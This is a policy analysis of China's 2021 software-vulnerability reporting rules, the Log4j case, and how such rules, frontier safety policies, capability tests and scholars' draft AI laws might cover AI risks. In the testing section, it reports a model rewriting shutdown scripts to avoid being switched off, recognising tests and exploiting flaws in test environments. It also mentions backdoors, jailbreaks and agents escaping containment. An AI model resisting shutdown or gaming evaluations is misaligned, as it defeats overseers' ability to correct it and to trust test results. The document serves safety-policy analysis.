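China's rules on incidents mostly apply after something has gone wrong, but for software it also has binding rules on flaws that nobody has exploited yet. The Regulations on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities of Network Products (网络产品安全漏洞管理规定, 2021) require product makers to report security flaws to MIIT within two days. A similar duty for AI developers could alert officials to a model's weaknesses before anyone was harmed. But foreign researchers have found that reports under the software rules can reach China's intelligence services, which matters for anyone who wants to copy those rules.

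### What the rules require

MIIT, the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, issued the rules in July 2021, and they took effect that September. *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Duan and Xie, 2021) sets out the duties of each group the rules cover.

Makers of hardware and software have the heaviest duties. They must keep a channel open for reports of flaws, check each report immediately, assess how much damage the flaw could do and repair it in good time. They must also report the flaw to MIIT within two days. If the flaw is in a component from another company, they must tell that company, and if users need to install an update, they must warn and help them. Under the 2021 penalties, a maker that refused to correct a violation, or whose violation had serious consequences, faced a fine of 50,000 to 500,000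 yuan (up to about $70,000).

Network operators, which include almost any company with a website, must check and repair flaws in their own systems. Lawyers disagree about whether operators must also report those flaws. Chambers applies the two-day deadline to operators, but Linklaters' *US-China Tech* (2022) finds that the rules only encourage operators to tell the product's maker.

The rules also restrict people who find or publish flaws:

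- They must not publish a flaw before the maker offers a fix. If they think the public needs to know sooner, they must assess the flaw with the maker and report to MIIT and the police ministry, which decide on publication.
- When they do publish, they must include a repair or precaution.
- They must not exaggerate the danger or release tools designed for attacks.
- During major national events, they need the police ministry's approval to publish at all.
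- They must not give an undisclosed flaw to any foreign organisation or person except the product's maker.

The rules let researchers warn a foreign company about a flaw in its own product. Schneier (2021), in *China Taking Control of Zero-Day Exploits*, argued that this exception means the rules only block the trade in cyber weapons. (A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before the maker has a fix.) But researchers cannot warn a foreign government, a foreign security company or another manufacturer that uses the same part.

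### One flaw's route through the government

Suppose a researcher in Shenzhen finds a flaw in a German company's factory controller that lets a stranger stop a production line. She may tell the company. If the company's Chinese subsidiary supplies the controller in China, it then has two days to report the flaw to MIIT's National Vulnerability Database (NVDB).

The NVDB opened on the day the rules took effect. According to SESEC, a report must give the product's name, model and version, and describe the flaw's technical characteristics, the harm it could cause and how widely it could spread. This report would go to a section for industrial control products. The NVDB then passes the information to CNCERT and to the police ministry's cybersecurity notification centre.

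CNCERT runs a separate database, the China National Vulnerability Database (CNVD), and sends reports from it to partner organisations, which are supposed to use them to protect their customers. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), a study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, found that these partners include the Beijing office of the 13th Bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. Another partner is Beijing Topsec, a military contractor that the study connects to the hack of the American insurer Anthem. The factory controller's flaw could therefore reach an intelligence office in two steps, even though the rules do not require anyone to send it there.

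Flaws can also reach the Ministry of State Security more directly. The rules encourage people with no reporting duty to submit flaws to any of four state databases, including the ministry's China National Vulnerability Database of Information Security (CNNVD).

### Evidence of offensive use

Only Chinese nationals with a Chinese phone number can access MIIT's platform, and only between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m., so Cary and Del Rosso had to study it largely from outside. They reconstructed the route from official documents, membership lists, procurement records and archived web pages, and compared the number of flaws each database published before and after the rules.

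CNCERT published a few hundred industrial control flaws a year in its database from 2018 to 2020, but only ten in 2022. The ban on publishing flaws before they are fixed probably explains some of the fall. But if MIIT were passing flaws on to manufacturers, they would have released fixes and the flaws would have appeared in the database later. At least one foreign company told the researchers that it was reporting its own flaws to MIIT but hearing nothing back about flaws that others had found in its products. This is consistent with the figures, though one company's experience is weak evidence.

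Under a programme that does not depend on the 2021 rules, the Ministry of State Security has 151 partner companies that must supply flaws to CNNVD. Cary and Del Rosso added up the minimum requirements for membership and calculated that these companies employ at least 1,190 people to look for flaws and hand over at least 1,955 a year, including 141 critical ones. These figures are based on quotas, so the real totals could be different.

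The evidence that the ministry uses flaws from its own database, CNNVD, is older and stronger than the evidence that it uses flaws from the MIIT database. Cary and Del Rosso cite a 2017 analysis by the security company Recorded Future, which found that CNNVD probably delayed publishing serious flaws while Chinese hackers used them. For the MIIT database, they show who has access to the reports but do not trace a particular flaw from a company's report to an attack. They also cite Microsoft, which considered the 2021 rules a likely cause of an increase in Chinese groups' use of zero-days, but they caution that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend.

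*China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, states without such qualifications that the Ministry of State Security exploits flaws submitted to the government. Leaked chats suggest that the police ministry also had access to flaws. In them, employees of the Chinese security company i-Soon discussed asking the ministry for zero-days that hackers had found at the Tianfu Cup, a Chinese hacking contest (Insurance Journal, 2025).

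When Cary and Del Rosso asked CNCERT for comment, it referred them to its page of press releases. Other countries also collect software flaws to use in attacks. *Comparing the American and Chinese Zero-Day Pipelines* (Uren 2025) discusses a later Atlantic Council study that urges the United States to strengthen its own supply. The Chinese system differs in that the law requires companies to contribute to it.

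### Log4j

Less than three months after the rules took effect, a Chinese engineer found one of the most serious software flaws ever. It was in Log4j, a free program for recording what a computer system does, which developers had built into thousands of other programs. An attacker could run commands on a victim's machine just by getting Log4j to record a specially written message.

Chen Zhaojun, a security engineer at Alibaba Cloud, emailed the details to the Apache Software Foundation, the American non-profit behind Log4j, on 24 November 2021, as security researchers normally do. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, reconstructed what followed in its *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022). Apache's volunteers worked on a fix in public view. On 9 December a Chinese security company posted a partly hidden picture of an attack on WeChat, and Apache rushed out the update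 the next day. The Chinese embassy in Washington told the board that Alibaba notified MIIT on 13 December. ZDNet's *Chinese regulators suspend Alibaba Cloud over failure to report Log4j vulnerability* reports that MIIT had already heard from a third party on 9 December.

On 22 December Chinese media reported that MIIT had suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months as a partner in its platform for sharing information on cyber threats. In *MIIT suspends Alibaba Cloud as cybersecurity partner* (Ma 2021), sources close to the ministry attributed the suspension to Alibaba reporting the flaw too late and not effectively supporting the ministry's work on threats and vulnerabilities. The South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owned, noted in *Apache Log4j bug* that MIIT had made no public statement. The ministry did not answer the review board's question about a penalty.

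Alibaba probably did not break the reporting rule. Apache makes Log4j, so Alibaba had found a flaw in somebody else's product. Cybersecurity Help's *Chinese authorities suspend deal with Alibaba for failing to report Log4j flaw* relays the newspaper's point that the two-day duty covers a company's own software. MIIT could reply that Alibaba's own products contained Log4j and so were vulnerable too. Other companies learned from the suspension to tell the ministry early, even if the rule does not require it.

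If Alibaba had reported within two days of emailing Apache, MIIT would have known about the flaw 13 days before the public did. The ministry could have used that time to help Chinese hospitals and banks prepare, or Chinese hackers could have used it to break into foreign ones. The review board found no sign in classified or unclassified information that state hackers from China, Iran, North Korea or Russia used the flaw before 9 December. It still worried that the Chinese law could give the government early access to unpatched flaws and that the penalty would discourage researchers from following Chen's example.

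### Do the rules already cover AI?

Linklaters explains that a "network product" is hardware, software or a system that collects, stores, transmits or processes information according to set rules and procedures. Its examples include computers, industrial equipment and application software. A chatbot app seems to qualify. A file of trained parameters is harder to classify because it does nothing until other software runs it, and nobody wrote the "rules" it follows. A regulator could call it part of a software product, but a developer that only publishes open weights could reasonably object.

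The rules already apply to many security problems in the ordinary software around a model. *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, by Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues, counts 2,130 AI-related entries for 2025 in CVE, the main international list of software flaws, a third more than in 2024. Several areas have many serious flaws, including software that connects agents to outside tools. If an agent escaped through a hole in a commercial test environment, the maker of that environment would have to report the hole, but nobody would have to report that the agent was able to find it.

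Flaws in the model itself are different. Cary and Del Rosso describe a software vulnerability as a flaw in code that attackers can exploit. The table applies that description to four problems, but a Chinese regulator might classify them differently.

| Problem | Is it a vulnerability? | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A hole in the software that runs an agent | Yes | An update |
| A planted backdoor, which makes a model misbehave when it meets a secret trigger | Probably, because an attacker can use it | Retrain or replace the model, if someone discovers the backdoor |
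| A jailbreak, a way of wording a request that gets past a model's safeguards | Arguably, though the "attacker" may be an ordinary customer | Filters and further training |
| A tendency to deceive evaluators | Doubtful, because there may be no attacker | Further training, which may only teach the model to hide it |

The problem closest to loss of control therefore fits the 2021 rules worst. The two-day reporting duty also covers only flaws in products that a company provides, so a developer that discovered deception in an unreleased model could argue that it had not provided anything yet. The Interim Measures have the same gap for unreleased models.

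MIIT can adapt its system to new industries by adding specialised databases. By 2023 the NVDB had five, including one for internet-connected vehicles and another for mobile apps. None was for AI, but a database for AI products would fit this pattern, and TC260's framework already calls for sharing information on AI vulnerabilities. Deciding what to put in it would be harder. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute that helps oversee MIIT's platform, acknowledged in *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) that AI is harder to test than traditional networks and data, and that existing management methods do not fit it well.

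### Why a model is harder to repair

Some defenders protected their servers from the Log4j flaw by deleting the one file known to contain the dangerous code. A model's tendency to deceive cannot be removed this way, because it is spread across the model's parameters.

Instead, a developer can train the model further on examples of good behaviour. If a jailbreak works by asking for a nerve agent recipe in the form of a play, the developer can teach the model to refuse such plays. A user might then try a poem or another language. The developer can test thousands of variations, but not every one. The new training may also make the model refuse harmless questions about chemistry.

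A company that runs the model on its own servers can add a filter or withdraw the model, and the change reaches every customer at once. Apache had no such control over Log4j. It had no list of the software's users, and the review board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer.

Open-weight models combine the two difficulties, and even a good fix takes effect only for people who choose to install it. A hospital that runs vulnerable software wants the update because it is the potential victim, but a criminal who uses an open model to write malicious software will choose to keep the old version.

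The rule against publishing a flaw before a fix is available also suits open-weight models poorly. It makes sense for ordinary software because users can protect themselves once the fix is out. If an open-weight model has a flaw that nobody can fix, a researcher might have to stay quiet indefinitely, and companies building products on the model would not learn of the danger. If the developer releases a safer version, the researcher may publish, but anyone who has the old version can then use the published method on it. The rules leave decisions about early publication to MIIT and the police ministry, so officials would decide which AI safety research the public could read.

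### What to copy and what to change

The two-day deadline is the most obvious part to keep. Unlike TC260's framework, the software rules set a time limit and specify who receives the report and what it must contain. The duty to tell suppliers and customers would be useful too. A company that built a medical chatbot on somebody else's model and found a backdoor in it would have to warn the model's developer, which could warn every other company using the model.

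There is also a good argument for compulsory reporting. The American review board relied on voluntary cooperation, which it received from nearly 80 organisations and individuals. Yet it could not find an authoritative source on how often attackers had exploited the Log4j flaw, partly because most reporting was voluntary. Cary and Del Rosso accept that a central database could give China a real defensive advantage. If security companies can see all the reports, they can learn to detect an attack before a fix exists, though Cary and Del Rosso could not confirm that companies have this access.

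A two-day reporting duty for AI, however, would need a threshold. People constantly invent jailbreaks, and reporting every one would make the few that matter hard to spot. A regulator could limit the duty to methods that reliably unlock help with weapons or cyberattacks, and to signs of deception or resistance to shutdown. The regulator would also need to extend the duty to models still in testing and define when the two days begin, since evidence of deception may build up over weeks of experiments.

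Restrictions on researchers are a worse model for AI. Dark Reading's *China's Claim on Vulnerability Details Could Chill Researchers* (2021) reported that experts expected the rules to discourage research, even among Chinese citizens living overseas. Academics have found many of the known weaknesses in AI models, and they need to publish their methods so that others can check them. The same jailbreak may also work on models from several companies. If the software rules applied, a researcher in Beijing could warn each developer, Chinese or foreign, but not a foreign government's AI testing team, even though that team might be best placed to identify the other affected models.

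A US export rule from May 2022 adds to this problem. According to Linklaters, it requires companies to get a licence before they disclose certain vulnerabilities to Chinese organisations with government ties. A US company's Chinese subsidiary could therefore have to report a vulnerability to MIIT within two days while its parent was still waiting for a US licence. Microsoft complained that the rule would discourage cooperation on security. China's wider secrecy and data export laws create further obstacles.

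The hardest problem to solve may be that reports could be used in attacks. A report that a model is unusually good at breaking into power companies' systems warns the people who defend them, but it also shows an intelligence service which model to use. If the report included the jailbreak that unlocked this ability, the service would not need the developer's help. MIIT could withhold such reports from CNCERT's partners and forbid using them in attacks. That would reassure some Chinese developers, but foreign companies could not check whether the intelligence services complied.

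## Testing for dangerous capabilities before an emergency

A duty to report a model's weaknesses only helps if developers look for them, and China's current rules mostly have them check for unlawful text. Developers could instead test for dangerous capabilities and decide in advance how to respond to a bad result. For example, a developer could commit to withholding any model that can break into a hospital's network without human help. It would test each new model on simulated networks of increasing difficulty. If a model broke into the easier ones, the developer would protect it better against theft and restrict who could use it, before any real hospital was attacked.

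A plan like this is a *frontier safety policy*, a developer's commitment to take specified measures if its model crosses a set capability threshold. The American developer Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to Zhang and colleagues. They cite the researcher Holden Karnofsky, who calls these promises "if-then commitments" and argues that they let companies prepare without first agreeing on whether the danger is close.

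In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had reached a threshold in its policy, so it strengthened protections against theft and jailbreaks as a precaution.

### The proposal to make these policies compulsory

Zhang and colleagues want Chinese regulators to require frontier safety policies. They compare these policies to building codes that require fire resistance, which prevent fires, rather than to fire escapes, which limit the losses. Chinese emergency management has four phases, and the policies mainly serve the two that come before the response.

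| Element of the policy | Phase | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Prevention and preparedness | Defines which abilities would be dangerous, including some its models do not have yet |
| Planned safeguards | Prevention and preparedness | Writes down what each threshold triggers, from stricter filters to a pause in release |
| Contingency plans | Prevention and preparedness | Sets up a direct channel to the authorities and prepares for an emergency |
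| Dangerous capability tests | Monitoring and early warning | Tests its models at set intervals |

The tests can be questions about dangerous subjects, long practical tasks for an AI agent, or *human uplift studies*, which measure how much a model helps people compared with their other tools. An uplift study might give two groups of students the same laboratory problem and let one group use the model and the other only a search engine. Uplift studies take longer than question tests, but their results are much more relevant to emergency planners.

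Under the proposal, developers would also share threat information with each other, as six American companies have agreed to do. Companies that rent out computing power would monitor their machines for signs of a model copying itself, which could reveal an escape the developer had missed.

Zhang and colleagues compare capability testing to the monitoring behind China's earthquake warnings. The comparison slightly overstates how reliable testing is, because monitoring does not affect an earthquake, whereas some models can recognise a test and may behave differently during it.

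The proposal would make the policies compulsory by extending GB/T 45654-2025, the recommended standard used in the filing of public AI services. Under that standard, a provider first prepares documents showing that its training data complies with the rules, its staff labelled the data properly, and it has a plan for monitoring the service. The model is then assessed for the 31 security risks. The standard also calls for plans to manage security emergencies.

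Zhang and colleagues would add a frontier safety policy to the documents, and they would add tests for catastrophic risks to the assessment. At a minimum, the policy would name several capability thresholds that the model has not yet reached and the safeguards for each. Regulators could have developers run a set of tests that Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit research institute, has already built.

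Adding dangerous-capability tests to the filing process would be fairly easy because companies already go through it. But tests at that stage would come too late for an agent that escapes during internal testing. Zhang and colleagues want precautions throughout research and development, so regulators would need another checkpoint, perhaps at the start of a large training run.

### Similar rules in Europe and the United States

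The European Union, California and New York all expect large developers to plan around dangerous capabilities.

| Place | What the developer must plan | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| European Union, code of practice (July 2025) | A safety framework before the model goes on the market, with risk tiers based on capability | Voluntary, but companies that do not sign must show in another way that they comply with the EU's AI Act |
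| California, SB 53 | A published framework for catastrophic risks, which the developer must follow | Binding since January 2026, with fines of up to $1 million |
| New York, RAISE Act | Almost the same as in California | Binding from January 2027, with fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations |

The European code has two features that China could copy. First, developers choose "trigger points" during a model's life, such as an amount of training computation, at which they run further, lighter tests. These tests would help with models that escape before release. Second, developers must include at least one risk tier that no current model has reached, and estimate when their own models will exceed the highest tier. If a Chinese developer told MIIT that it expected to have a model capable of attacking power grids in eight months, grid companies could use that time to prepare.

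California lets developers set their own thresholds, so a company in a hurry could set them too high to have much effect. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether China should follow California or have regulators prescribe safeguards at fixed levels of risk.

### Yellow lines and red lines

Chinese researchers have written their own thresholds. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework as a template for developers to adopt. Its *red lines* mark unacceptable outcomes, and its *yellow lines* are early warnings that a model is getting close to one. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) had already proposed adding the yellow line to policies like Anthropic's. Models below the line would need only basic testing, while models above it would need much stronger evidence of safety.

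One of the framework's red lines for biology is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents", as Zhang and colleagues quote it. Before training, a developer would predict the model's abilities from its planned size. Once the model existed, the developer would test it with WMDP-Bio, a set of questions about hazardous biology, and LAB-Bench, which covers biological research skills. High scores could put the model in the yellow zone, where the developer must add protection and oversight before going further. A model that crossed the red line could face limits on release or further development.

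The scores alone cannot determine which zone a model belongs in. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a companion to the framework's second version, which came out in July 2026, considers four things together: what the model can do, who might misuse it, where it runs, and how well society could withstand the harm. Suppose a model can explain why a virus culture keeps dying. If people can only reach it through a monitored website, the company can refuse suspicious questions and close accounts. If the weights are public, a trained microbiologist could remove the refusals and ask in private. But if every supplier of made-to-order DNA screened orders, that person might still fail to get the material.

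This approach is realistic but leaves a lot of room for argument. Any good biology tutor lowers barriers slightly, so two honest reviewers could disagree about whether a model had crossed the threshold. A company with a launch date would have a reason to prefer the more lenient answer.

Shanghai AI Laboratory tested models against these red and yellow lines in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). No model crossed a red line in any of the seven risk areas. None crossed the yellow line for cyberattack or uncontrolled AI research, but most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation.

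The cyberattack result soon looked out of date. The laboratory and its partners also built PACEbench, a more realistic hacking test with several machines and working defences. AI Safety in China reports that seven frontier models could exploit some individual flaws, but did much worse in complex networks and never got past real defences such as firewalls. The researchers concluded that current models did not yet pose a significant threat in real attacks. In February 2026 the laboratory added 17 harder scenarios, according to *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026). By July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. A reassuring test result can be out of date within months, so a rule requiring one test before release would not be enough.

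The laboratory's work may still influence official standards. Its director, Zhou Bowen, chairs a group whose vice-chairs come from CNCERT, a police research institute and other state bodies. AI Safety in China reports that at the group's first meeting in March 2026, he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and suggested that countries could recognise each other's test results.

### The government institute's tests of coding models

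In November 2025, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under MIIT, published test results for 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI. CAICT had the models write code from a description, rewrite existing code, and explain code in words. It checked whether they made mistakes and whether they helped with attacks.

AI Safety in China gives the main results:

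- People without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts.
- 9.5% of the outputs could cause real harm without any changes.
- Models rejected fewer than 40% of the more advanced attempts to trick them.
- They resisted 53.7% of the requests to rewrite code for a malicious purpose.

CAICT rated two models as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable". These results are compatible with PACEbench's, because CAICT measured how much a model helps a human attacker, while PACEbench measured how far a model gets by itself. A country could face many more amateur hackers well before it faces an AI model that can hack autonomously.

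CAICT's tests were useful to companies choosing a coding model, but they came too late to keep the two high-risk models from the public because the models were already open. Anyone who wanted the most compliant one could keep using it.

In a longer report that month, CAICT ranked AI risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It gave "medium-low" priority to loss of control over artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most tasks). CAICT judged that the harm would be very severe, but that it was unlikely in the near term and the technology was immature. Data leaks from chatbots in some industries ranked higher, at medium priority, because they were much more likely, though less harmful. CAICT still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control.

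That ranking is understandable for an institute that has to deal with today's data leaks, and the July 2026 intrusion doesn't prove it wrong, because the ranking concerns a more extreme danger. But likelihood is a poor basis for deciding when to start preparing, especially for a danger that might arrive suddenly. If-then commitments suit this situation well because they require the expensive safeguards only once a model reaches the threshold.

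CAICT also found that foreign tests focus on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests focus on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values. CAICT left biological, chemical and nuclear weapons out of its report, even though its president, Yu Xiaohui, had publicly stressed those risks.

### Concordia AI's tests in 2026

Concordia AI runs a monitoring platform that fills part of this gap. According to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, the platform began by tracking models from 15 developers worldwide for four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. Concordia AI launched a second version on 19 July 2026 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Its newsletter, AI Safety in China, announced that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. 新浪科技 reported that a forum at the conference that day also released five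 pieces of research, including grading rules and an emergency response plan.

A more detailed test, Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), followed in November. DeepSeek paid a fee agreed in advance but had no say in the methods or findings. The model was less dangerous than the best open and closed models in all five areas tested. It could help people find and exploit software flaws but couldn't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biology tests and might help with laboratory problems.

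The shutdown test is the most relevant to loss of control. The model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40% of the relevant cases without additional guardrails, and in 12% with them. TC260 describes this behaviour in version 3.0 of its framework, and here an outside tester measured it in a named Chinese model.

The percentages may not reflect how the model would behave in real use. Concordia AI found that it often recognised that it was being tested, including in the shutdown test. It also sometimes searched for answers directly or exploited flaws in the test environment. But even the 12% would be worrying in an agent with access to important systems.

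When Concordia AI adapted its jailbreaks to the model's defences, safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails restored between 18 and 47 points, with the biggest gain in biology, but a criminal running the model at home would leave them out.

The assessment probably also understates the worst case, because Concordia AI tested the model only by sending it requests. In the framework for open-weight models that Concordia AI and Z.AI published the same month, Tse and colleagues argue that such testing shows only a lower limit on the danger. They consider it necessary to try malicious retraining before an open-weight release, because a capable attacker would do so.

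### Catching an agent while it works

Tests will miss some bad behaviour, so developers also need to notice it while systems are in use. The May 2026 guidelines on AI agents call on developers to get better at detecting improper behaviour, blocking it and recovering from it.

An agent assigned to sort a company's email might start deleting it instead. *Detection* could mean software that compares the agent's actions with its instructions and raises an alarm after the first few deletions. *Blocking* would mean cutting off the agent's access to the mailbox, preferably through a control that the agent can't reach. To *recover*, the company would restore the messages from a backup and check its logs for anything else the agent had changed.

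CNCERT had warned about this kind of deletion when the OpenClaw agent spread earlier in the year. Zhang and colleagues report that the AI Industry Alliance, a state-backed association, then told organisations to monitor agents in real time for abnormal behaviour and to shut down, trace and correct any risk as soon as they found it.

More detailed standards may follow. AI Safety in China describes a major standards body's 90-page report, which covers 11 threats from agents and proposes eight new standards. In April 2026, TC260 listed agent safety and guardrails among its priorities for the year.

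Detection and blocking have to be very fast if the agent is good at hacking. In a minute, an office agent that deletes email does limited damage, but an agent that has escaped a test environment might already be on somebody else's server. Developers can use capability tests to identify which agents need the strongest containment before anyone switches them on.

### Promises and published results

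Chinese developers have promised to do much of this testing. In December 2024, 17 companies, including Baidu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance, signed the AI Industry Alliance's safety commitments. They promised to assess models before release, keep testing them afterwards, and set up ways to manage vulnerabilities and fix them promptly. The tests would include *red teaming*, in which people try to make a model misbehave.

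The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of Chinese institutions, hosted the launch of an expanded version in July 2025, which five more companies signed. IT之家 reported that it added international cooperation and the prevention of frontier AI risks, and that CAICT planned to work with the signatories on disclosure and testing. Zhang and colleagues quote one new promise, in which companies agreed to look harder at how people could abuse AI in "frontier fields". Those fields could include weapons, but the promise does not set a threshold or specify what a company must do after a bad result, so it falls well short of a frontier safety policy.

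There is little public evidence that companies have kept these promises. The American research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), only 31 had a published safety result that readers could match to the model, and only nine had one at or before launch.

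Those figures are somewhat unfair to the companies, because many of the releases came before the commitments and they may have tested models privately. DeepSeek, for example, reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking in 2025 without publishing the results. But a hospital or power company can't learn of a risk from private tests unless the developer shares the results. Zhang and colleagues also cite a Concordia AI survey in which only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published risk evaluation results.

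An earlier international promise produced no better results. Zhipu (now Z.AI), MiniMax and 01.AI were among twenty companies that agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to set thresholds and publish safety frameworks. None of the three had published a framework by the time Zhang and colleagues wrote, but neither had five other signatories. Z.AI has since helped write the November 2026 framework for open-weight models, which offers guidance to the whole industry but does not commit Z.AI to anything.

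Companies can also weaken a policy after publishing it. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing collective action problems. A developer that stops alone may fall behind its competitors. Zhang and colleagues take this as a reason for binding rules, which would apply to all competitors in a country at once. They accept that government rules can become rigid, that companies checking themselves may underreport, and that tests will be less useful against unforeseen dangers.

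### Models that nobody can withdraw

A frontier safety policy usually depends on the developer being able to restrict a model later. Publishing the weights removes that option, so Tse and colleagues recommend stricter thresholds for open models. A model whose abilities are acceptable in a monitored service might be too dangerous to publish.

They adapt the three zones accordingly. In the green zone, the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, it restricts the release or makes it gradual, for example by starting with approved researchers. In the red zone, it suspends the release. Z.AI took a similar gradual approach with GLM-5.3 in August 2026, when it let selected security companies test the model before it widened access and finally published the weights.

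A gradual release gives defenders time to repair their systems, but everyone eventually gets the model. Its safeguards therefore have to survive retraining, and current ones mostly do not. Tse and colleagues cite research in which retraining on as few as ten unrelated examples undid the effects of the best methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge.

Keeping hazardous knowledge out of a model from the start works better. In recent studies, models that never saw hazardous material in training were much harder to retrain for harm and did no worse at unrelated tasks. These results support TC260's advice, given since 2024, to exclude sensitive weapons data from training. But a model can still use documents that someone gives it later, and researchers don't know exactly which material produces which abilities.

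Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks specific to open-weight models because they found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. They may be right, but an emergency team would still find an open model harder to deal with. If later tests put a published model in the red zone, the developer could only ask others for help, such as asking hosting sites to check who downloads it.

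## Incident and emergency provisions in scholars' draft AI laws

A national AI law could turn Chinese developers' voluntary tests and promises into legal duties. The legislature has not passed one, but two groups of legal scholars have written complete drafts, neither of which is a government bill. Both drafts include rules on monitoring, incident reports and emergencies.

### The drafters

Zhou Hui leads the group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences that published version 1.0 of the Model AI Law in August 2023. He is deputy director of the academy's office for research on cyber and information law. The drafters of version 2.0 came from 20 academies and universities and one company, and included government advisers on AI legislation, according to MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024). The latest version is Zhou, Cao and colleagues'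 *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, from June 2025. Its 30 drafters include Fu Hongyu of Alibaba and Hong Yanqing, the law professor who praised TC260's framework for addressing existential risks.

All three versions would require permits for AI on a high-risk list and simpler registration for everything else. *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.2.0* (2024) also covers the governance of open-source AI. Version 3.0 introduced a "safe harbor" for liability over generative AI, help for small companies, and protection for whistleblowers. The whistleblower protection is the most useful of these for emergencies, because an employee may be the only person willing to tell officials about a worrying test result. The articles described below are from version 1.0, and their numbers and wording may differ in later versions.

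Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law led the other group, whose seven members come from six universities and CAICT, the MIIT research institute. The group published *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) in March 2024 as a scholars' suggestion draft (学者建议稿, "Scholars' Draft") with 96 articles.

DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* calls the connection between the Model Law and any eventual Chinese law uncertain, but treats the text as an early sign of how some influential policy thinkers approach the subject. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) note in *Artificial Intelligence "Law(s)" in China* that experts did much to shape an earlier law, China's Personal Information Protection Law. All five of these scholars are also listed as drafters of version 3.0 of the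 Model Law, so they are not neutral judges of how much such drafts achieve.

### Incident reports and emergency plans

Suppose a pharmacy chain builds a chatbot on another company's model, and an attacker uses a flaw in the model to extract patients' records. The pharmacy is the provider, and the other company is the developer.

Under Article 34 of the Model Law, a developer that learns of an incident must act immediately and notify the provider. The provider must deal with the incident, inform its users and report to the authorities. The report must explain how the incident happened, how far it spread, what the provider has done, what users can do to limit the damage, and how to contact the provider. If the provider can effectively prevent actual harm to users, it does not have to inform them unless the authorities require it to.

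The article also requires the provider to tell the developer about an incident. If the developer finds that the problem arose during research and development, it must warn every other provider and suspend or withdraw the product until it fixes the problem. In this example, a bank that used the same model would get a warning before anyone attacked its own chatbot.

Article 43 of the Scholars' Draft, by Zhang Linghan and colleagues, is simpler. It requires developers and providers to handle incidents immediately and report major ones promptly, under a procedure that government departments would write later. Neither draft defines an AI security incident or sets a reporting deadline in hours, whereas network operators now have four hours to report serious cybersecurity incidents.

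The Scholars' Draft is stronger on emergency plans. It requires them from developers and providers of *critical AI*, a category that includes AI in critical infrastructure, AI that significantly affects people's lives, freedom or dignity, and large foundation models (general-purpose models on which others build products). Government departments would also write an emergency plan that grades incidents by harm and extent and sets measures for each grade. They would hold regular drills and organise drills for providers of critical AI. The government plan would be the dedicated AI plan that China's emergency system currently lacks.

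The Model Law makes an emergency response mechanism a condition for getting a permit, so companies that do not need a permit could operate without such a mechanism. The government would also have to set up a response mechanism, but the text does not mention grades or drills.

| | Model Law, version 1.0 | Scholars' Draft |
|---|---|---|
| Lead authority | A new National AI Office (Article 12) | Existing departments, each in its own field, under a coordination mechanism (58–60) |
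| Monitoring by companies | Identify and reduce risks during development and use, and keep records for three years (38) | Check for vulnerabilities, watch for attacks in real time and keep logs (41) |
| Monitoring by government | Collect and analyse risk information and issue warnings (51) | Collect and analyse security information and issue warnings (63) |
| Who reports an incident | The provider (34) | The developer or provider, if the incident is major (43) or involves critical AI (56) |
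| To whom | The responsible authority | The department that oversees AI in that field |
| How fast | No fixed deadline | "Promptly" |
| Emergency plans | A condition for permits (25), plus a government response mechanism (51) | For critical AI (56), plus a government plan and drills (62, 63) |
| Power to suspend | The office can suspend permits (28) and risky activities (54) | Companies can interrupt their own critical AI (56), and departments can suspend a business as a penalty (82) |
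| Most capable or critical systems | Foundation models need risk management and a supervisory body made up mainly of outsiders (43) | Critical AI needs a security team and yearly assessments (52, 54), and general AI needs alignment and regular assessments (77) |
| Maximum fine for a company | 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 4% of the previous year's revenue (61) | 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover (82) |
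| Research and open source | No general exemption | Both exempt (95) |

The Scholars' Draft requires more of both companies and officials after an incident than the Model Law does. The two drafts' rules on permits, however, fit Wang and colleagues' contrast between a centralised, precautionary Model Law and a more flexible Scholars' Draft.

### Permits, suspension and fines

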